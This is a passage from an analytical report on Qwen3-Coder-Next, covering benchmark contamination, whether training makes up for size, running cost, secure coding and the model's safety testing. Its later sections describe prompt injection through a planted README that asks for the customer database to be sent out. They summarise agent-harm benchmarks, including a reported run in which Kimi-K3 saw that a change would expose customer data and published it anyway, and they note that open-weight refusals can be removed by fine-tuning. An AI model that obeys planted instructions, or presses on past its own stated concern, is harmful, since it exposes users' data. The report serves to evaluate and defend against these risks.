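### Contamination or harder tasks?

Qwen3-Coder-Next dropped from 71% to 40%, but models from other companies dropped too, so its drop may be a weaker sign of contamination than it looks. It can't have learned the January fixes from its pretraining data, because collection ended in September. The table's SWE-bench Verified results are the Qwen team's own, run in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold most like SWE-rebench's. The February scores come from the SWE-rebench leaderboard, and the January scores from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*.

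| Model | SWE-bench Verified | January tasks | February tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 43.8% | not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.4% | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 37.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.1% | 40.0% | 54.4% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 31 points lower on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller drop than Claude Opus 4.5's or Kimi K2.5's. On the February tasks its drop was the largest of the four models listed, at 16.7 points, but Kimi K2.5's was 12.3, a difference of two or three tasks. So there is no consistent sign that Alibaba's model benefited more from contamination than its rivals did, though they may all have benefited, as OpenAI's tests of three companies' models suggest.

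The January and February rounds both used fresh tasks, so contamination can't explain why the four models with scores in both gained between 13 and 21 points from January to February. The January tasks must have been harder, or the January rules less favourable, and this alone accounts for nearly half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 31-point drop.

The February tasks may still be harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-rebench warns that its scores may be lower because it collects tasks automatically and can't guarantee that all of them are solvable or well described. The project also selects tasks by difficulty, according to its dataset page (Andriushchenko, 2026), but the page doesn't specify whether this means removing easy tasks, impossible ones or both.

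A third possible explanation, between the other two, is that the model is familiar with the projects. The 57 February tasks come from 46 projects, many presumably much less famous than Django. A model trained on thousands of discussions about Django can locate things in its code, even if the training data didn't include a particular fix. This helps with real work on Django but not with a company's private code, so the lower scores are a more realistic guide for most users.

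Contamination and harder tasks probably both contribute, but the published results don't show how much each does. Because the weights are public, an outsider could run Qwen3-Coder-Next on all 860 tasks in Andriushchenko's dataset, which are sorted by month, with the same rules and see whether its score falls for tasks dated after September 2025. Models with other cutoff dates would serve as a control, because harder tasks would lower every model's score in the same month, while contamination would make each model's score fall after its own cutoff.

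## Does training make up for size?

Qwen3-Coder-Next does about as well on SWE-bench Verified as downloadable models that use 3 to 12 times as many parameters per token. The Qwen team credits its training for this. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Qwen3-Coder-Next matches models with 10 to 20 times as many active parameters.
2. The number of active parameters measures what a model costs to run.
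3. The match is due to agentic training.
4. So agentic training, and not size, drives the ability of coding agents.

The team's own wording is more careful. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says the results suggest "scaling agentic training, rather than model size alone, is a key driver". Few people would disagree with this, since it allows that size may matter too. The version in the list is more interesting because, if it were true, developers could stop building very large models for coding.

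### Does the model match much larger ones?

Alibaba Cloud made the claim about 10 to 20 times as many active parameters for SWE-Bench Pro. These are the scores from the technical report:

| Model | Active parameters | Compared with Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not published | | 51.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published | | 50.5% | 43.0% |
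| Kimi-K2.5 | 32 billion | 10.7 times | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 12.3 times | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32 billion | 10.7 times | 45.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 billion | 1 | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 10 billion | 3.3 times | 40.8% | 39.1% |

Among the models in the table with published sizes, the largest ratio is about 12. A ratio of 20 would require a model with 60 billion active parameters.

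In SWE-agent, all three models with more than 10 times as many active parameters as Qwen3-Coder-Next score higher, by 2.4 to 4.6 points. It beats only MiniMax-M2.1, which has 3.3 times as many. In mini-SWE-agent, it beats DeepSeek-V3.2 by 6.3 points, mostly because DeepSeek-V3.2 scores much lower there than in SWE-agent. On 731 tasks, a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. Kimi-K2.5 is therefore probably better than Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-4.7 is about level with it, and the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2 depends on the scaffold. "Comparable" is fair, but "slightly behind models with 11 or 12 times as many active parameters" would be more exact.

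The scores on SWE-bench Multilingual are similar:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.2% | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 66.2% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.7% | 62.3% | not reported |
| GLM-4.7 | 63.7% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 62.8% | 56.2% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.3% | 55.5% | 61.8% |

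Qwen3-Coder-Next is close to the other downloadable models in SWE-agent and OpenHands, but about 6 points behind three of them in mini-SWE-agent. MiniMax-M2.1 has about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's active parameters but beats it in all three scaffolds. So active parameter count predicts these models' rankings poorly, which supports the team's general view. But MiniMax has its own training methods, so its results are only weak evidence about Alibaba's.

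### The gap on hard tasks

Claude Opus 4.5 leads Qwen3-Coder-Next by about 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, 9 to 12 on SWE-Bench Pro and 9 to 16 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lead comes from size. The Qwen team concedes that its model's small number of active parameters and lower training compute limit its ability, and that a gap remains on complex, large-scale tasks. It plans to narrow the gap by training on harder projects, so it doesn't see a larger model as the only way to improve.

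*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) compares two models from the same family on SWE-bench Verified to see where small models fall short. It uses human estimates of how long each task would take an experienced engineer.

| Estimated time | Tasks | GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) | GLM-4.7 (355 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
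| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

The small model solved one of the 45 hardest tasks, and the large one solved 16. Those 45 tasks make up only 9% of SWE-bench Verified. A small model that matched GLM-4.7 on everything else but failed every hard task would score 3 points lower overall, which is within the margin of error. Two models can therefore have nearly equal overall scores and still differ greatly on hard tasks.

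Zhou and colleagues ran each task only once, and GLM-4.7-Flash is much weaker than Qwen3-Coder-Next, so these percentages don't apply to the Qwen model. The Qwen team could answer the question for its own model by publishing its scores at each difficulty level.

### Do active parameters measure cost?

Alibaba Cloud also places the model on a "strong Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model in the comparison is both cheaper and better. If active parameters are the measure of cost, this isn't much of an achievement, because the model with the fewest is always on the frontier, however low its score.

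Real costs depend on other things too. The memory has to hold all 80 billion parameters, and an agent that takes more turns processes more text. Zhou and colleagues measure cost as

GPU-hours = running time × number of GPUs

The number of GPUs depends mainly on the total size of the model and the space it needs for stored text. The running time depends on active parameters and the number of steps. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored highest of the models with under 40 billion parameters, at 61.2%, but the low-cost system uses GLM-4.7-Flash because the Qwen models took many more steps.

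Qwen3-Coder-Next also seems to rely on extra turns. Alibaba Cloud says the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rises as the agent gets more turns, and the technical report lists as a limitation that the model needs extra turns on some complex tasks.

| Model | Solved | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 1.3 million | $1.12 | $1.72 |
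| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 3.1 million | $0.75 | $1.23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.7% | 2.5 million | $0.37 | $0.63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 1.5 million | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.6% | 2.3 million | $0.13 | $0.24 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 54.4% | 8.1 million | $1.67 | $3.07 |

Kimi K2.5 needs 10.7 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-Coder-Next, but Qwen3-Coder-Next used 5.3 times as many tokens. Nearly all of its tokens were stored text that the software didn't have to process from scratch. Only about 122,000 per task were new, compared with about 94,000 for Kimi K2.5, so Kimi K2.5 still needed about 8 times as much computation for new tokens. If the software had processed every token from scratch, Kimi K2.5 would have needed only twice as much.

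Stored text still requires computation, however. The 8.1 million tokens were spread over 154 turns, so the model's context averaged about 53,000 tokens. At that length, attention adds over 10 billion operations per new token to the 6 billion for the weights. Attention adds operations for Kimi K2.5 too, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 8.

### A worked example

The $1.67 works out at about 20 cents per million tokens. This is more than some providers charge for new input, so the organizers apparently gave no discount for stored text, as in January. The following estimate adds one, under these assumptions:

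- The agent uses 8.14 million tokens per attempt, 98.5% of them stored, and solves 54.4% of tasks, as in February.
- Of the 122,000 new tokens, the model writes 50,000 and reads the rest. SWE-rebench doesn't publish this split.
- Prices are those that *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a study of how to choose between models, lists for Qwen3-Next, which has the same size. They are $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $1.20 for output and $0.03 for stored text. The last price is itself an assumption, based on Alibaba's usual 80% discount.
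- Failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and the user can recognize them.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | 8,015,000 | $0.24 |
| New input | 72,000 | $0.01 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.06 |
| One attempt | 8,137,000 | $0.31 |
| One solved task ($0.31 ÷ 0.544) | | $0.57 |

Changing the split between input and output keeps the final cost between $0.48 and $0.71, but removing the discount on stored text raises it to $2.34. The provider's policy on stored text therefore affects the cost far more than the price of output does.

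Qwen3-Coder-Next costs $0.57 per solved task, a third as much as Claude Opus 4.6. But it costs more than Kimi K2.5, which has over ten times as many active parameters, and more than twice as much as MiniMax M2.5, which solved the same share of tasks. Fewer active parameters therefore don't necessarily mean a smaller bill for someone who pays by the token. Prices also reflect competition and how busy a provider's machines are, so they are an imperfect measure of the resources used.

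The example also leaves out the time it takes to check the result. If checking each attempt costs r dollars, the cost per accepted solution becomes

(c + r) / p

where c is the price of an attempt and p is the success rate. With the figures above, Opus 4.6 becomes cheaper than Qwen3-Coder-Next once r exceeds about $3.70. For a programmer paid $60 an hour, that is less than four minutes. A company with good automatic tests can save money with the small model, while one whose programmers read every patch would probably do better to pay for the higher success rate.

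Another option is to try a small model first and call a large one only if it fails. The average cost is then

c_small + (1 − p_small) × c_large

which is lower than using the large model alone if the small model's cost per solved task is below the large model's cost per attempt. At $0.57 against $1.12, Qwen3-Coder-Next would pass this test with Opus 4.6 as the fallback. At $2.34 it would fail. The real saving would be smaller than the formula suggests, because the tasks left over for the large model would be harder than average.

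Zhou and colleagues simulated such a system with the two GLM models and found that it used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone while solving at least as many tasks, but the average wait rose from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes. The system used the benchmark's own tests to decide when the small model had failed. A user with weaker tests would accept some bad patches, so the result is a best case.

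### What training changed at the same size

Qwen3-Next has the same size and pretrained base as Qwen3-Coder-Next, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the extra training did. The technical report does this on tests without an agent, and includes the older Qwen3-Coder-480B on the coding tests.

| Test | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 52.9 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
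| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest problems) | 51.8 | 58.9 | 44.9 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1875 | 2100 | 1800 |
| EvalPlus (short Python functions) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| FullStackBench, English (many kinds of programming) | 62.3 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 66.6 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| AIME25 (mathematics contest) | 69.6 | 83.1 | |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics contest) | 54.3 | 70.2 | |
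| HMMT, November 2025 | 68.1 | 75.6 | |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.9 | 87.7 | |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 73.5 | 74.5 | |

Size can't explain any of the differences between the first two models. The extra training raised the Aider score by 13.3 points and produced large gains on contest problems, while general knowledge stayed level. But scores fell by 2 to 3 points on short functions, full-stack programming and database queries.

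The gains in mathematics are surprising for a coding model. The Qwen team concludes that skill in reasoning about code transfers to mathematics. This is plausible, since both require long chains of exact steps, but mid-training also included web pages chosen for their mathematical content. Memorized answers could also explain some of the gains. Collection of the main training data ended on 30 September 2025, after AIME25 and the February HMMT but before the November HMMT. The model made 44% fewer errors than Qwen3-Next on AIME25 and 35% fewer on the February HMMT, but only 23% fewer on the November HMMT. With about 30 problems per contest, this difference is only weak evidence of memorization. The model still gained 7.5 points on the November contest, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation.

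The technical report gives no SWE-bench scores for Qwen3-Next, the most important comparison for an argument about coding agents, but other evidence allows a rough estimate. In August 2025, Qwen3-Next was level on SWE-rebench with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which Gupta and colleagues later measured at 51.36% on SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen3-Next model in the SWE-Universe experiment also started from 50.3%. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 72.44% in Gupta and colleagues' test, so the extra training probably added about 20 points.

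That large effect comes from all the extra training combined. Mid-training included huge amounts of ordinary code as well as agent runs, and one of the specialists practised on problems without tools. Nobody has trained a version of Qwen3-Coder-Next with the same amount of code and no agentic data. The evidence that training helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that agentic training in particular does.

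### The large model behind the small one

Qwen3-Coder-Next also outscores its teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 12 times as many active parameters. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the larger model scored 67.56% on SWE-bench Verified, 4.9 points below Qwen3-Coder-Next. It scored 38.90% on SWE-Bench Pro, where Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 43.39% even without the leaked project history. On SWE-rebench's February tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 54.4% and Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 44.7%.

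A student can outperform its teacher because it learns only from the teacher's successes. If the teacher fixes a bug in one of four attempts, the Qwen team discards the three failures and trains the student only on the success. Reinforcement learning then lets the student's specialists find their own solutions.

These results show that a smaller model can do better than a larger one, but it may have needed the larger one to do so, since much of its mid-training data came from the 480-billion-parameter model. In effect, the team moved some of the computing cost of a large model from use to training. This makes sense for a model that many people will run, because Alibaba pays to produce the larger model's data only once.

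The team could find out what size still contributes by giving the large model the same new training. The closest published result is Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified after training on the SWE-Universe tasks, but that model differs from Qwen3-Coder-Next in more than size.

### Later small models

Gupta and colleagues tested several generations of Qwen models in the same scaffold, so the effect of size can be compared with the effect of newer methods. The table lists the models from the oldest generation to the newest.

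| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 51.36% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | 480 billion | 35 billion | 67.56% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion | 3 billion | 72.44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 74.36% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 72.92% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 76.24% |

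The two oldest models belong to the same series, and the larger one leads by 16 points, so size clearly mattered in that generation. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores almost 22 points higher than the older 30-billion-parameter model, though it is only slightly larger and has the same number of active parameters. Newer methods therefore raised the score more than a twelvefold increase in active parameters had.

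Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also matches the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next, at about 72%, with less than half the memory. This supports the view that training can make up for size. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Gupta and colleagues let the Qwen3.6 models write out their reasoning before acting, which Qwen3-Coder-Next doesn't do. However, they turned this off for Qwen3.5-27B on SWE-bench Verified, and it still scored 1.9 points more than Qwen3-Coder-Next.

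Active parameters still matter within a generation. Qwen3.6-27B uses nine times as many per token as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and leads it by 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro without the leaked history, and 7.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. More active parameters may also save steps. In SWE-rebench's February round, Qwen3.5-27B solved 58.9% of tasks using 2.6 million tokens per task, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 53.7% using 4.8 million.

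The models' design also changed between generations, along with their training. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that, before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat the larger Qwen3.7-Plus on 8 of 14 benchmarks. It did so with about a third of the active parameters and a third of the training tokens, or roughly a ninth of the training computation. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and coding, but not work as an agent. The result shows that a better design can also make up for size, so a small model's success isn't necessarily evidence for agentic training. Zhou and colleagues list reinforcement learning and better training data as likely reasons for the rise of small models across several companies, but say their study can't separate the causes.

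Small models still lag well behind on harder tests. On DeepSWE, whose tasks require much larger repairs, Gupta and colleagues measured 44.77% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.00% for Moonshot's Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 is presumably far larger, since the earlier Kimi-K2.5 already had a trillion parameters. With two attempts per task, the Qwen model's score rose to 61.68%. It can evidently solve many of these tasks, but not reliably, and reinforcement learning is well suited to that problem because it makes occasional successes more frequent. More training may not be enough for the 38% of tasks that the model typically fails twice.

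## Writing secure code, finding flaws and refusing misuse

A coding agent can write code that passes all of a project's tests but still has a security flaw. The appendix of the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* reports tests of how well the model avoids such flaws in the code it writes and recognizes them in existing code. It doesn't report tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests or ignores instructions that a stranger has planted in the files it reads. These abilities are largely separate, so a model that usually writes safe code may also write malware on request.

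### Writing code without security flaws

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that measures how quickly a server responds. The function inserts the server's address into a line of text and runs that line as a command. This works for ordinary addresses, but if an attacker adds a second command to the address, the function runs that too. The functional tests use ordinary addresses, while the security tests add a command that creates a file and then check whether the file exists.

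The Qwen team used two benchmarks for secure coding. SecCodeBench has 53 Java tasks, most of them based on past flaws in Alibaba's own software. The model either writes a function from a description or repairs a flawed one, with or without a hint to avoid security flaws. Severe flaws count for more in the score. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a solution full credit only if it both works and withstands an attack.

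| Test | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodeBench: write | 61.2 | 52.5 | 43.4 | 43.1 | 29.4 |
| SecCodeBench: write, with hint | 69.5 | 73.2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| SecCodeBench: repair | 76.4 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| SecCodeBench: repair, with hint | 83.7 | 83.9 | 76.4 | 65.8 | 64.9 |
| CWEval: works | 80.17% | 92.27% | 91.55% | 83.53% | 72.44% |
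| CWEval: works and is secure | 56.32% | 74.75% | 71.72% | 54.71% | 46.39% |

When writing Java without a hint about security, Qwen3-Coder-Next leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 8.7 points, or roughly five of 53 tasks, which could be chance. With a hint, Opus 4.5 leads by 3.7 points, so it can avoid many of these flaws but often doesn't unless prompted to. The score without a hint is probably the better guide to everyday use, since few people add a security reminder to every request.

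Opus 4.5 leads by 18.4 points on CWEval, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. The two benchmarks cover different languages. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and none in Java. A model can be good at avoiding the typical flaws of Java web software and still make memory errors in C.

The scoring may differ too. In SecCodeBench-V2, a model whose code fails the functional tests gets the error messages and up to three more tries before the security tests begin. The Java part of that version also has 53 cases, so the Qwen team may have used the same set and procedure. Retries would make failures to write working code count for less than they do on CWEval, where fewer of Qwen3-Coder-Next's programs work than Opus 4.5's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 70% of its working CWEval programs are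 secure (56.32 ÷ 80.17), compared with 81% for Opus 4.5. If its programs worked as often as Opus 4.5's and the same 70% of them were secure, it would still be about 10 points behind.

SecCodeBench may also favour Qwen3-Coder-Next. Seven people co-authored both the benchmark's report and the model's. The single-turn specialist was trained to write secure code and repair vulnerabilities, the same two tasks the benchmark tests. Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that using internal cases makes it less likely that models have seen the answers in training. This is convincing for Anthropic's models but less so for Alibaba's, which were also trained on in-house data. None of this shows that the team trained on the test, but CWEval is the more neutral comparison. On CWEval, Qwen3-Coder-Next scores about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 and far below both Claude models.

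Newer agents haven't solved the problem either. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) built 450 tasks in seven languages from 150 real vulnerabilities. The tasks range from filling in one function to rebuilding a whole source tree. The best of six frontier agents produced working, secure code on only 25% of them.

### Recognizing a flaw: the PrimeVul pairs

For the second skill, the Qwen team used pairs of functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of real C and C++ code by Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. One function in each pair has a security flaw and the other is the repaired version. At least 80% of their text is the same. An invented pair for the web shop could look like this:

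```c
/* Flawed */
if (i > count) return NULL;
return names[i];

/* Repaired */
if (i >= count) return NULL;
return names[i];
```

The shop has 101 products, numbered from 0 to 100. A request for number 101 gets past the first check, and the program reads memory beyond the end of the list. The second check rejects that request. A model that only reacts to risky-looking code will give both versions the same label.

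Each pair has four possible outcomes. The table gives them as percentages of all pairs.

| Model | Both labels right (P-C) | Both called flawed (P-V) | Both called safe (P-B) | Labels reversed (P-R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 20.55 | 38.60 | 26.57 | 12.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.02 | 50.06 | 37.28 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.52 | 83.38 | 4.93 | 3.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.51 | 1.00 | 91.60 | 3.88 |
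| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.88 | 53.01 | 41.29 | 4.64 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next labelled both functions correctly in 0.88% of pairs, the worst result of the five models. The Qwen team mistakenly presents this score, called P-C, as the best. Its table marks P-C with a downward arrow, meaning lower is better, and the text says the lowest score indicates "superior performance". Ding, Fu and colleagues define P-C as the share of pairs in which the model gets both labels right, and their tables mark it with an upward arrow. *Let the Trial Begin* (2025) also treats a high P-C as a sign of accurate detection.

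The Qwen team's other figures confirm this. A correct pair contains two right labels, a reversed pair none, and any other pair one. The share of right labels is therefore

accuracy = 50% + (P-C − P-R) / 2

For Qwen3-Coder-Next, this gives 48.1%, close to the 48.33% the team reports. The model had the lowest accuracy of the five, slightly below the 50% expected from a coin toss. If 0.88% were an error rate, it should have had the highest.

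The team also calls the model's F1 score of 51.37% competitive. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged functions that really are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed functions that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that flags every function has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100% on these pairs, for an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than the score of any of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closest, at 65.93%, mainly because it called both functions flawed in 83% of pairs. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) finds the same problem in other published results.

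The model labeled both functions correctly in 0.88% of pairs, while random guessing would do so in about a quarter. In 94% of pairs, it gave both functions the same label, which is always wrong for one of them. In the few pairs where it gave different labels, it was usually wrong about which function had the flaw.

The test is also harder than most real reviews. Ding, Fu and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to judge a function alone, because its safety can depend on checks elsewhere in the program. In the example, the first version would be harmless if every caller rejected numbers above 100, and an agent with access to the whole project could check whether they do. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score* gives about 22% as the best result on any released set of pairs from a general model without extra training, and 64% for a system of several agents that first writes down what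 the code is supposed to do. A low score therefore doesn't rule out Qwen3-Coder-Next being useful in a larger review system, but relying on it to check a single function would be unwise.

Its results in threat analysis, which involves interpreting reports about attackers and their methods, are also weak. On AthenaBench-Mini, it came last of the same five models in five of six tasks. It did well on general knowledge, scoring 85% against 94% for Claude Opus 4.5. It identified attack techniques in 44% of cases, against 85.5% for Opus, and the group behind an attack in 8%, against 29%. Its F1 score for choosing countermeasures was 5.5%, against 68.39% for Opus. The Qwen team describes these results as comparable to those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, which is true of some tasks but not of identifying attack techniques, where those models scored 60% and 66%.

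### Harmful requests

The technical report contains very little about safety training. The team writes that the in-house part of the fine-tuning data focused on "alignment quality and safety behaviors", and that they filtered some answers for security. The report doesn't describe which requests the model should decline, and it includes no refusal rate and no test with planted instructions.

A search for independent safety tests of Qwen3-Coder-Next found none. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a study of requests for malicious code, uses the model as one of five judges to label the requests but does not test it. An August 2026 copy of Cisco's AI security leaderboard lists Qwen3-Next and two older Qwen3-Coder models, but not Qwen3-Coder-Next.

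There are good reasons to test whether Qwen3-Coder-Next refuses misuse. *Code as a Weapon* argues that coding models should meet a higher standard than chat assistants, because a single answer can be a working weapon. A model that writes a keylogger supplies the tool itself, which goes further than sharing general knowledge about how keyloggers record passwords.

Earlier coding models often failed this standard. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen sets of test requests. In one, RMCBench (2024), eleven models refused only 28.71% of 473 requests for malicious code. They refused 40.36% of requests written in ordinary language but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to work on. The second figure is more worrying for an agent, which nearly always starts from existing code. These models are too old for their results to predict how Qwen3-Coder-Next would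 behave, but a test of it should include both kinds of request.

### Planted instructions

Suppose the web shop's agent opens the README file of a public library while fixing `page_count`, and the file contains an instruction to send the customer database to an outside address "to complete the setup". This is a prompt injection. The user's request and the README arrive as text in the same input, so the model has to work out which instructions to follow.

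*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 212 tasks that carry this or a similar risk. In some, the user asks for the harmful action directly. In others, the instruction or a misleading signal is in a file, a search result or the output of a command. Programs check whether the harm occurred, for example whether a fake password reached the attacker's server. Each task also has a harmless version, and a model is scored only on tasks whose harmless version it completes in all four runs. Otherwise a model could look safe because it was too weak to do the task.

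The table shows the share of these tasks on which a model caused harm in at least one of four runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | 20.9% |

The rates are high partly because a task counts as harmful if even one of its four runs causes harm. If Qwen3.5-27B were equally likely to cause harm on every task, a rate of 88.2% over four runs would mean 41% per run, since 1 − 0.59⁴ is about 0.88. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the true average per run is somewhere between 41% and 88%. Feng and colleagues also adjusted the tasks using the small Qwen3.5-4B, aiming for ones on which it caused harm, which may have made the test especially hard for Qwen3.5-27B.

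Qwen3.5-27B is one generation newer than Qwen3-Coder-Next and slightly better at fixing bugs. Its results are indirect evidence about Qwen3-Coder-Next, because the two models were trained differently, but they give no reason to expect Qwen3-Coder-Next to be safe with untrusted files. Qwen3.8-27B, which is the same size as Qwen3.5-27B, caused harm about half as often, so a small model can be much safer.

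The scaffold matters here too. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. Feng and colleagues think this is partly because Codex instructs models to keep going until the task is done. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 noted that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change. A useful test of Qwen3-Coder-Next would therefore need to cover the scaffolds people actually use, rather than produce a single score.

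Isolation is safer when the scaffold enforces it. In another run, an agent treated a program as suspicious and tested it on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The program could still write anywhere and left ten junk files in the real project. A container with no stored passwords and no open network access would have limited the damage whatever the model did.

### What open weights change

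When users run Qwen3-Coder-Next on their own machines, Alibaba can't filter their requests, notice a pattern of abuse or close an account. Users can also remove any refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies, or they can start from the base model, which hasn't been through the safety part of the fine-tuning.

Retraining can also make a model safer. In *SecPO* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist planted instructions, which cut the success rate of attacks by about a factor of ten. In one attack that still worked, a README claimed that the project's tests required a helper file with a weak, outdated method of scrambling data. The retrained model wrote the file and also finished the user's task. It likewise finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 attacks that succeeded on one test platform, so a completed task doesn't show that nothing went wrong.

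A company could apply such training to its own copy of Qwen3-Coder-Next without waiting for Alibaba, but an improvement reaches other copies only if their owners install it. If someone discovers a dangerous weakness, Alibaba can publish new weights and take down the old ones, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded or the compressed versions they have made.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to an attacker's abilities, which the Qwen team hasn't measured. The team lists exploiting vulnerabilities and hacking contests as work for future models. The poor results on PrimeVul and AthenaBench suggest limited skill in security analysis, but writing simple malware takes much less of that skill than finding a new flaw. Stronger coding models can now be downloaded too, so withdrawing this one would probably do little to stop misuse.
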